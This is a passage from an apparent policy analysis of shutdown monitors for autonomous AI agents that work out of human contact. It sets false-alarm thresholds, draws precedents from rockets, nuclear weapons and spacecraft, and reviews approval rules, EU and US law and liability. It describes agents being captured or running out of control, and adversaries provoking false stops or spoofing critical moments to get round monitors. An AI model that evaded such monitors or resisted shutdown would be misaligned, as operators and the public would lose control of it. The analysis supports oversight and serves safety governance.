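So 63% of healthy agents would shut down needlessly, even though only about 1% of agents would be compromised during those 100 checks. A monitor that checked hourly for 60 days would make 1,440 checks, and almost no agent would finish.

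| False alarms per check | Chance of compromise after an alarm | Stopping pays if L is more than | No false stop in 100 checks | No false stop in 1,440 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 111 × M | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 8% | 11 × M | 90% | 24% |
| 0.01% | 47% | 1.1 × M | 99% | 87% |

Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent. If the monitor mistakes a lasting feature of the agent's surroundings for tampering, it will probably make the same mistake every hour. In the extreme case where all 100 checks give the same result, 99% of healthy agents would avoid a false stop, but sending a replacement into the same surroundings wouldn't help the other 1%.

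### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each check in isolation, so it leaves out the chance that an adversary will later capture a healthy agent that is left running. Suppose the false alarm comes with 50 checks left, and the total chance of compromise over those checks is about 0.5%. If no later safeguard would catch the problem, stopping is worthwhile once L is about 71 times M, instead of 111 times. If the monitor would catch 90% of these later compromises in time, the ratio falls only to about 105.

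Other omissions favour letting the agent continue. L should include only the harm that shutting down the agent would prevent, and if an adversary has already copied the model, a shutdown won't recover the copy. L is also smaller if the monitor is likely to catch the problem an hour later, unless the agent could do serious harm within that hour.

M can also change during the mission. An agent that delivers everything at the end has the most to lose on its last day, while one that has already sent its main results has much less to lose.

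The one-in-10,000 rate of compromise is probably the weakest number in the example, since nobody has run such agents for long enough to measure it. If the true rate is one in 1,000, an alarm raises the chance of compromise to about 8%, and the ratio needed falls to 11. If it is one in 100,000, an alarm raises the chance to only 0.09%, and the ratio needed rises to 1,111. A tenfold error in this rate matters as much as a tenfold error in L.

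Finally, stopping can do harm of its own, as when an agent is halfway through repairing a power grid. If a stop does damage S whether or not the agent is compromised, the condition becomes:

p > (M + S) ÷ (M + L)

If M is $1 million and L is $200 million, the threshold without this damage is 0.5%, so an alarm that puts p at 0.9% justifies stopping. If stopping itself does $1 million of damage, the threshold rises to 1%, and the same alarm no longer justifies it.

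### When nobody can put a limit on the harm

The largest potential losses are the most uncertain part of L. If 999 of every 1,000 missed stops cost $100 million each, and the other leads to a lasting population of rogue agents that does $1 trillion of damage, the average loss is about $1.1 billion. The catastrophe accounts for 91% of that average, so an operator who left it out as too speculative would underestimate L by a factor of 11.

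This supports Ee and colleagues, but only up to a point. As L grows without limit, the threshold falls towards zero, until the agent should shut itself down regardless of what the monitor finds. If the possible harm really has no limit, even a very sensitive trigger isn't enough, and the operator should not deploy the agent. Ee and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they write that if operators can't meet the proposed standards, the prospect of catastrophic damage probably makes high-risk uses unjustifiable.

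### Provoked alarms and loosened triggers

An adversary who learns what sets off a monitor can cause false alarms, and this becomes easier the more readily the agent stops. If 100 copies of the agent share a trigger, the adversary may be able to stop them all in the same way.

For a spying agent, the risk of a false stop may be acceptable. Someone trying to set off its alarm has presumably noticed it, which makes capture more likely, so stopping is probably right anyway. But when an agent defends a hospital's network, an attacker may simply want it out of the way, and the harm from a false stop then includes whatever the attacker does next.

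Operators may also weaken the trigger themselves. If 63 of their first 100 missions end in false stops, they will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, and they will see each uneventful month afterwards as evidence that they were right. Their incentives add to the temptation, because an operator who expects to pay for only 1% of the damage from a missed stop has a financial reason to stop after a single alarm only if the total damage exceeds about 11,100 times M. A very cautious setting that operators soon abandon may therefore protect the public less than a milder one that they keep.

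Engineers have faced versions of this question for decades with rockets, nuclear weapons and spacecraft. They have answered it differently in each case, largely because the harm done by an unnecessary shutdown, or by a failure to shut down, varies from one system to another.

### Rockets

If a rocket veers towards a populated area, a flight safety system can end the flight, often by destroying the rocket. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its draft guide for launch companies, *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), defines a reliable flight safety system as one that ends the flight when required and does not end the flight of a rocket that is working normally.

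The requirement depends on how many people a failure could hurt. The measure is the number of casualties to expect outside the areas that the operator controls, assuming that the rocket has failed:

| Expected casualties per failure | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or fewer | No flight safety system |
| Between 0.001 and 0.01 | A system with a reliability of at least 90% |
| More than 0.01 | A highly reliable system |

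The FAA also limits the expected casualties from ending the flight to 0.01. Designers of an agent's fail-safe could adopt a similar limit.

An older US rule, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, sets separate limits for the equipment that sends the termination command. It must have a predicted reliability of 99.9%, and the chance of sending an unwanted command during a flight must be below one in 10 million. The rule thus limits unwanted commands more strictly than failures to send a needed one, which seems to be the opposite of erring towards termination. A rocket needs the command only when something goes wrong, whereas an unwanted command could end any flight. But even if one flight in 100 needed the command, the equipment could fail to deliver it once in 100,000 flights, which is 100 times the limit for unwanted commands.

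Regulators can demand low rates of both mistakes because good equipment makes both rare and a rocket's danger is fairly easy to measure. Instruments track its position and speed, and engineers can calculate where the debris would land. An agent's conduct is harder to measure, so its operator will probably have to accept more false stops in order to miss fewer necessary ones.

Launch rules also account for cases where M falls to almost nothing. Operators must work out the limits of a useful mission, and the FAA (2021) doesn't count collecting data about a failure as useful. Once a rocket can no longer achieve anything useful, the operator loses little by destroying it. An agent's operator could likewise decide before release what would make the mission pointless, and have the agent stop at that point even if the monitor has found nothing wrong.

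Under the FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), launch companies calculate in advance how long a rocket may fly without tracking data, with separate calculations for flight over populated areas. The guidance also covers aborting before the flight safety system itself fails. An agent could likewise stop while its monitor can still enforce a shutdown. FAA slides on the same guidance describe a conditional limit, a line that a rocket may cross unless its data show a malfunction or it can no longer complete a useful mission. Similarly, an agent might be allowed to enter an unfamiliar part of a network if its files and memory pass their checks, but have to stop if they don't.

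Launch companies can't simply loosen these requirements after losing a few rockets. In April 2023, SpaceX's Starship broke up slowly. Jonathan O'Callaghan of Aerospace America called it a rare example of a termination system failing to work adequately. The FAA required SpaceX to prove it had fixed the problem before launching again.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon must always work when its owners want it to and never go off otherwise, which weapon designers call the always/never problem. Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, explains that any part added to prevent an accidental explosion can also fail and turn the weapon into a dud. A dud is like an agent shutting itself down needlessly (a false stop), and an accidental explosion is like an agent failing to shut itself down when it should (a missed stop).

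Early attempts to set an acceptable risk were crude. One US military study assumed that the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a limit of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for the less powerful atomic bombs. In 1968, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set much stricter limits, and essentially the same standards still apply:

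| Situation | Maximum probability of an accidental nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and handling, before the pre-arm signal | One in a billion over a weapon's lifetime |
| An accident or other abnormal situation, before the pre-arm signal | One in a million each time |
| After the pre-arm signal, where an explosion would endanger the aircraft carrying the bomb | One in 1,000 |

*Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) gives the full text of the limits, including the much looser one that applies after the pre-arm signal, which prepares a bomb for use. It also gives the definition of an abnormal situation as one in which designers don't expect the weapon to remain fully reliable. In a crash or fire, then, they accept a dud to prevent an explosion. This is probably the clearest precedent for Ee and colleagues' position, because the designers give up the mission when conditions become abnormal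 and the alternative could be catastrophic.

Stating the limits was easier than showing that weapons met them. By the late 1960s, dozens of weapons had been in accidents without a nuclear explosion, but Weaver explains that this was too few for a meaningful estimate. In 1961, a bomber carrying two bombs broke up over North Carolina. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one of the bombs. A single switch prevented a nuclear explosion, but a count of accidents would record this only as another one without an explosion.

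Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories therefore stopped relying on probabilities alone. They surrounded the critical parts with barriers that keep out electrical energy, and designed the arming signals to be unlike anything an accident could produce. They also designed switches that stay in the safe position when damaged. An agent's designers can't measure the probability of capture either, but they could take the same approach and make sure a damaged safeguard leaves the agent unable to act. Such safeguards would get in the way more often in an agent than in a nuclear weapon, because an agent has to work continuously, while a weapon spends almost its entire life doing nothing.

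Nuclear weapons also provide some evidence that operators resist false stops. When Sandia's engineers proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the US Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable. Even in the 1970s and 1980s, the engineers routinely waited years or decades for approval and money to make improvements they considered urgent. If an army resisted safeguards against an accidental nuclear explosion, an intelligence service may well resist a monitor that keeps ending its missions.

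### Spacecraft

A spacecraft normally responds to a serious fault by entering safe mode and waiting for instructions. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to design practice at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls for the craft to hold this state for at least two weeks. Entering it by mistake must not endanger the craft. Designers can allow a spacecraft to stop itself fairly readily because people on Earth can usually restart it.

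Shutting down can still mean losing work. In October 2016, the Juno probe went into safe mode about 13 hours before its closest approach to Jupiter, and according to Astronomy's *NASA's Juno spacecraft entered safe mode* (2016), it collected none of the data planned for that flyby. Juno continued its mission, and NASA JPL's *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode* reports only four unexpected safe modes since the probe arrived at Jupiter in July 2016.

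The Cassini probe put itself into safe mode six times between its launch in 1997 and late 2010, according to NASA JPL's *Engineers Assessing Cassini Spacecraft*. That is about once every 19,000 hours. An agent that stopped itself at that rate would have about a 93% chance of completing a 60-day mission without stopping.

During a critical event, such as entering orbit, NASA reverses the usual priorities and puts completing the event ahead of the spacecraft's safety, because a craft that stops its engine at the wrong moment may fly past its destination. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) calls such an event "hard" if its failure would have irreversible consequences.

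Hayden and Tumer also describe what a false stop can do at such a moment. When the NEAR probe fired its engine to enter orbit around the asteroid Eros, the normal jolt of ignition exceeded a safety threshold that engineers had set too low. The software aborted the manoeuvre, and a mistake in the abort procedure then left the craft tumbling and firing its thrusters thousands of times, which wasted fuel. NEAR reached its orbit about a year late. Mars Polar Lander was destroyed after a false touchdown signal made it switch off its engine about 40 metres above the surface. They point out that checking the altimeter or the state of the landing legs could have prevented the crash.

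On 4 July 2015, ten days before its flyby of Pluto, the New Horizons probe entered safe mode because of a timing flaw in its commands. NASA found no fault in its hardware or software. The flyby could not wait for a repair, so the team had already planned an "encounter mode" in which the probe would not enter safe mode. As The Planetary Society's *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* explains, the computer would instead restart after a problem and rejoin its schedule in about seven minutes. The team had also planned to make each of the most important observations more than once, spaced so that a single restart could not ruin every attempt. A stop would therefore do much less harm to the mission, and the probe would still respond to its faults.

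The comparison supports letting an agent's operator suspend shutdown during critical moments in only a few cases, mainly when stopping would itself endanger people, as it might in the middle of the power grid repair. A probe near Pluto endangers nobody, so M rises during the flyby while L hardly changes, but an agent may be able to do the most harm to other people at the moment that matters most to its mission. An adversary could also try to make the agent believe it was in a critical moment.

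### Responses short of shutdown

NASA also recommends that spacecraft have several levels of response to alarms where possible, starting with the mildest. If a faulty sensor could trigger a severe response, such as an irreversible hardware change, the craft needs independent detections to agree before it acts.

An agent could pause, give up some of its permissions or try to contact its operator. Suppose again that a false stop costs $1 million and a missed stop $200 million. Pausing until the next check costs $20,000 in delay and prevents 80% of the harm if the agent is compromised. After one alarm from the monitor with 1% false alarms, the average costs are:

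| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Continue | $1.78 million |
| Shut down | $0.99 million |
| Pause | $0.38 million |

If continuing and shutting down were the only options, the agent should shut down. Pausing is better than either, and with these figures it is the best response whenever the chance of compromise is between about 0.01% and 2.4%.

If the next check also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first check's, the chance of compromise rises to about 45% and the agent should shut down. A clean result lowers the chance to 0.09%, which still justifies a pause, and the agent can resume after another clean result. Any given pair of consecutive checks has only a one in 10,000 chance of raising two false alarms on a healthy agent. Running the same faulty check twice doesn't provide this protection, so the monitor needs a different source of evidence, as Mars Polar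 Lander had in its altimeter.

An agent can also use a pause to contact its operator. The Juno spacecraft, for example, points its antenna towards Earth when it enters safe mode so that people can take over the diagnosis. A spying agent risks revealing itself by making contact, but after an alarm that may be better than losing the agent or letting an adversary use it. If the operator can't answer, the agent has to resolve the alarm by itself or shut down after a set time.

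A pause does little against an adversary who already controls the machine, because they can still copy the agent's model and passwords. The response should therefore depend on what caused the alarm. The fingerprint of the agent's weights almost never changes for an innocent reason. If the fingerprint check gives a false alarm only once in a million checks, and the other figures stay the same, an agent that fails it is about 99% likely to be compromised and should shut down at once. Unusual spending or a slight change in behaviour has many innocent explanations, so a pause is usually the better first response, unless the agent could do irreversible harm before the next check.

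## Who may authorise an agent without oversight, and when should it not run?

Before releasing an agent, an operator has to choose its limits, its expiry date and how much evidence will make it shut down. If the agent then goes out of contact, nobody can revise those choices. Releasing the agent is the last decision a person is sure to control, so the rules for that decision have to provide many of the safeguards that live oversight would have provided.

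### Who approves the release?

Ee and colleagues suggest adapting the rules for covert action. In the United States, an intelligence agency typically needs the president's authorisation for a covert operation, and committees of Congress oversee it. Under their proposal, a president or minister might have to approve any high-risk offensive operation by an autonomous agent, after seeing a documented assessment showing that the operation is legal and that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of losing control. Legislators would receive classified briefings and annual reports, and could withhold funding. Staff who noticed strange behaviour would have a formal way to report it and protection from retaliation.

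Involving a senior official makes sense because outsiders would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. A unit that wants a foreign ministry's documents may give little thought to hospitals in other countries, whereas a head of government has to deal with those countries afterwards. But a president can't personally check whether a monitor would notice tampering, and a minister who signs authorisations every week could become as inattentive as any other tired reviewer. The quality of the decision will therefore depend mostly on the assessment behind it.

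Ee and colleagues suggest that developers could be required to write an assurance case. This might combine an inability argument, that the system couldn't do the harm even if it tried, with a control argument, that safeguards would stop it if it did try. Both are fairly easy to make for the invoice agent. Its model may lack the hacking skills to break into the bank, and the bank refuses payments to unlisted suppliers.

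Both arguments are weak for an autonomous cyber agent. The agent is by definition capable of serious damage, and when it is out of contact, its monitor has to work without a person to make the final check. The operator is left to rely on tests of the agent's alignment, which can't yet rule out rare but serious failures.

Ee and colleagues consider high-risk uses probably unjustifiable if operators can't meet the proposed standards. Many of the safeguards are still immature or untested, which implies that nobody should release such an agent on a high-risk mission today, though they don't draw that conclusion. They also don't specify which missions are high-risk or how far the safeguards must reduce the danger, so an official who badly wants a mission to proceed could classify it as low-risk. Launch companies are less able to do this because the FAA sets limits on expected casualties in advance.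 A government could likewise set a limit on expected damage before anyone proposes a mission.

For operations meant to destroy physical systems, Ee and colleagues suggest keeping a human on the loop at all times, with an immediate override. In their final recommendations, they say agencies should consider requiring an override mechanism in any agent capable of physical destruction or significant economic harm. The first recommendation covers only missions whose purpose is destruction, but an agent sent to spy on a power company might also be able to damage the grid. The second covers that agent, but an override is useless if nobody is watching or no command can get through. A stricter rule would require a human on the loop whenever an agent is capable of physical destruction, whatever its mission, so such agents could never go out of contact.

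### Should some agents be banned?

Ee and colleagues oppose a complete ban on autonomous cyber agents. They expect a ban to fail because governments have strong reasons to want these agents and haven't agreed to ban autonomous weapons despite years of talks. They also think it would block legitimate uses, such as gathering intelligence on illicit weapons programmes. Instead, they want states to promise not to use such agents against critical infrastructure, civilian targets or nuclear command systems.

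The major powers would probably refuse a ban. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the memo came exactly two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. The US government is unlikely to give up autonomous warfare when it is moving this quickly to organise it.

Releasing the agents is not acceptable just because states would refuse a ban. A ban can also have some effect without everyone's agreement. The 1907 convention on naval mines didn't strictly apply in either world war, because some of the countries fighting hadn't joined it, but it has influenced customary law. The narrower promises that Ee and colleagues prefer would depend on the same governments' restraint, and an agent that is out of control may not act as its operator promised.

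Others would prohibit systems that act without human control, and the case for this is strongest when nobody can intervene to correct a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as users hand over more control. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic urge the United States to adopt national prohibitions and regulations on autonomous weapons, and to work for a treaty that does the same.

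But a general rule against such systems would forbid too much. Nobody could have intervened in Perseverance's landing on Mars, and a jet's collision avoidance system is most valuable when the pilot has passed out. A rule against releasing agents that nobody can reach would need an exception for cases where the agent can do little harm to other people. It would also be difficult to enforce. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from a copy of the software whether a person is watching when it runs.

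A third view is that people can exercise control through the agent's design and the orders they give it beforehand. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, describes one form such orders could take. Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the commander sets a budget for the total. When the agent reaches the limit, it has to pause until a person authorises more. In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones have a budget of 5 each and a joint budget of 25. Their individual budgets add up to 40, so the group has to pause well before all the drones have used up their own. The budgets guard against harm from many small steps that would each be acceptable alone.

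Sahoo also wants agents to report at set intervals. If a drone misses a report, it may take only reversible actions until it has reported again. An overall score for the quality of human control equals the lowest of six measures, one of which is how recently the agent reported:

freshness = 1 − (time since last report ÷ longest permitted silence)

If the overall score falls below 0.2, the agent must switch to a predefined safe behaviour and do nothing on its own initiative. If the longest permitted silence is one hour, this happens after 48 minutes of silence, however well the agent does on the other five measures. So although Sahoo's system relies heavily on limits set in advance, it would stop a spying agent that went silent for weeks. The operator could avoid this by permitting several months of silence, but then the measure would barely change during the mission. Sahoo illustrates the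 system with an invented mission, so it isn't clear how well the scores would work in the field.

The main weakness of control by prior orders is that the commander has to give them without knowing what the agent will encounter. Whether a file deletion can be undone depends on whether there is a backup, so someone who scores the action in advance may get it badly wrong. By Baum and Laux's standard, a commander who sets a budget on Monday and then loses contact isn't overseeing the agent on Friday.

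In many cases, these three views lead to similar decisions. Few people would object to an invoice agent that works overnight within limits enforced by the bank. An agent that can destroy a power station and can't be called back should be rejected under all three views. The hardest case is a spying agent, because the operator gains most from keeping the agent silent and can argue that the agent is only meant to copy documents. That intention offers little protection if someone captures the agent or it gets out of control, so the agent's capabilities should count for more than its assignment.

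### What does the EU require?

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission online edition, text as of 27 July 2026). The people responsible must be able to monitor the system, understand its limitations, override its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

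A high-risk agent that nobody could reach for weeks would probably not comply. Its developer could argue that the article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that oversight may vary with the system's autonomy and context of use. Even so, it is hard to see how a timer alone could satisfy a requirement for oversight by people, because a timer that stops the agent doesn't let anyone monitor it or decide to intervene.

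The requirement doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union adopted a regulation that postponed it, and the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amended Act also has several exceptions:

- Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
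- The Commission can limit the requirement for some products if other EU laws protect people at least as well.
- Machinery, which includes factory robots, has moved to a list of products to which Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission can add similar requirements to the separate machinery rules.

Even after these dates, many agents will be outside Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The invoice agent probably isn't. An agent that repairs the power grid probably is, because the Act's high-risk uses include safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

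### What does the US military require?

The main policy for American weapons is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials and commentators often cite it as requiring a human in the loop, but Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it does not. Commanders and operators can exercise that judgement before the weapon is in use, so the policy is closer to control by design and prior orders than to human-in-the-loop oversight.

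Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. Some defensive weapons under an operator's supervision are exempt. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected surroundings differ substantially from those the officials reviewed. Ee and colleagues also propose senior authorisation, but for each high-risk operation rather than for a type of weapon. Approval by type would suit an agent poorly if it changed during a long mission. It might move into surroundings that nobody had reviewed when nobody could tell it to wait for another review.

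The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from selecting and attacking targets that an authorised person hadn't already selected if communications were lost or degraded. For example, if an operator had chosen a radar station and the link then failed, the weapon could still attack the station but couldn't choose a nearby truck instead.

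The 2023 directive replaced that version. Under its general policy, a weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other constraints its commander intended must either end the attack or get more input from its operator before continuing. If the link is down, it can't get that input, so it has to stop. This is in effect a fail-safe, but it depends on the weapon detecting that it has exceeded its constraints.

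The directive explicitly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines. Its terms are also under dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A spying agent is outside both the European and the American rules:

| Agent | EU oversight requirement | US weapons directive |
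|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Probably not | No |
| Agent that repairs a power grid | Probably, from December 2027 | No |
| Armed US military drone | No | Yes |
| Spying agent of an intelligence service | No | No |

The intelligence service may still need permission under its own country's laws, as the CIA does for covert action. But neither of these rules applies to the agents that are hardest for humans to oversee, and the domestic rules that do apply are often secret.

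### What have states agreed on?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would be illegal before they use it. Ee and colleagues argue that a cyber agent designed to cause material damage may count as such a weapon. They also raise the possibility that some agents would be unlawful in war by their nature. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets, and operators can't ensure this if they are likely enough to lose control of the agent. A country can use the review to refuse release, but it chooses its own method and can keep the result secret. The law of war also doesn't cover agents that governments use only for intelligence or covert action.

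No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but they decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026. Separate UN talks on cyberspace have produced non-binding norms against attacking critical infrastructure. Ee and colleagues think direct talks between governments, starting with the United States and China, may achieve more than UN negotiations.

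Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump mentioned agreement on "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

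Two years earlier, by contrast, the White House's written summary of a meeting between Biden and Xi recorded that both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A written text wouldn't have made the Shenzhen agreement binding, but it would have given each side something specific to hold the other to. The reported wording is also vague. A person is "involved" in an attack if they approve it, watch it or launch the agent weeks earlier. Both governments could therefore release agents that nobody can reach and still claim that humans are in control.

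### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose an agent released from one country gets out of control and disables hospital computers in another. International law requires states to take reasonable measures to prevent activities under their authority from seriously harming other countries, a duty called due diligence. The injured country would have to show where the agent came from and that the other state had been careless. If that state had tested the agent, restricted what it could do and fitted a monitor, it might have met its duty despite the harm.

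Ee and colleagues identify a gap in due diligence, which doesn't cover damage that the operator couldn't have foreseen. An operator can often say it didn't foresee what a runaway agent did. But anyone who releases an agent they can't call back knows it might do harm, even if they can't predict which hospital it will hit. The pre-release risk assessment would be good evidence of what the operator knew. That is another reason to require one, though it also gives officials a reason to write it vaguely.

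Strict liability would close much of this gap by making the responsible state pay whether or not it had been careless. Ee and colleagues want states to consider it for high-risk operations, such as those where loss of control would damage critical infrastructure. Space law provides a precedent in a 1972 convention, which makes a state that launches a satellite liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground, whatever precautions the state took. In 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union eventually paid 3 million.

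Strict liability would also change an operator's incentives. The mission in the earlier example is worth $5 million to its operator and has an expected damage of $10 million. If the operator always had to pay in full, the mission wouldn't be worthwhile. But if victims could prove who sent the agent and collect in only 30% of cases, the expected cost would fall to $3 million, and the operator would gain by going ahead. Strict liability would deter this operator only if victims succeeded more than half the time. Intelligence services design their operations to be deniable, so proving who sent an agent would be harder than identifying the owner of the satellite that fell on Canada.

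These duties apply mainly to states. Companies and criminals answer to domestic law, and criminal cases often depend on what the accused intended or knew. In the United Kingdom, it is illegal to make malicious software intending to use it for crime, or to distribute it knowing or strongly suspecting that someone will use it for fraud or damage. Ee and colleagues describe US law on distributing such software as ambiguous. Intent is harder to prove when an agent chooses its own methods. If a company tells an agent to find out what its competitors charge, and the agent breaks into a competitor's database, a prosecutor may be unable to show that anyone at the company wanted a break-in. A law against recklessness would fit such a case better, because the prosecutor would only have to show that the company knew of the danger and took an unreasonable risk.

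Several organisations may also share responsibility for one agent. One company trains the model, another builds the agent, and a third uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem" and argue that agents make it worse because each organisation has information the others need. For instance, the company that trained the model may know how it tends to fail, while only the company using the agent knows which accounts it can reach.

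Better records would help with all of these problems. Ee and colleagues suggest that governments could require developers to keep logs and a verifiable history of who has held and changed each agent. Because an agent's logs may be lost with it, the operator should also keep a signed record of the release, including the model's fingerprint, the agent's limits, the risk assessment and the name of the person who approved the release. This record would make it much harder for that person to deny having approved the release, though it wouldn't show everything the agent did.
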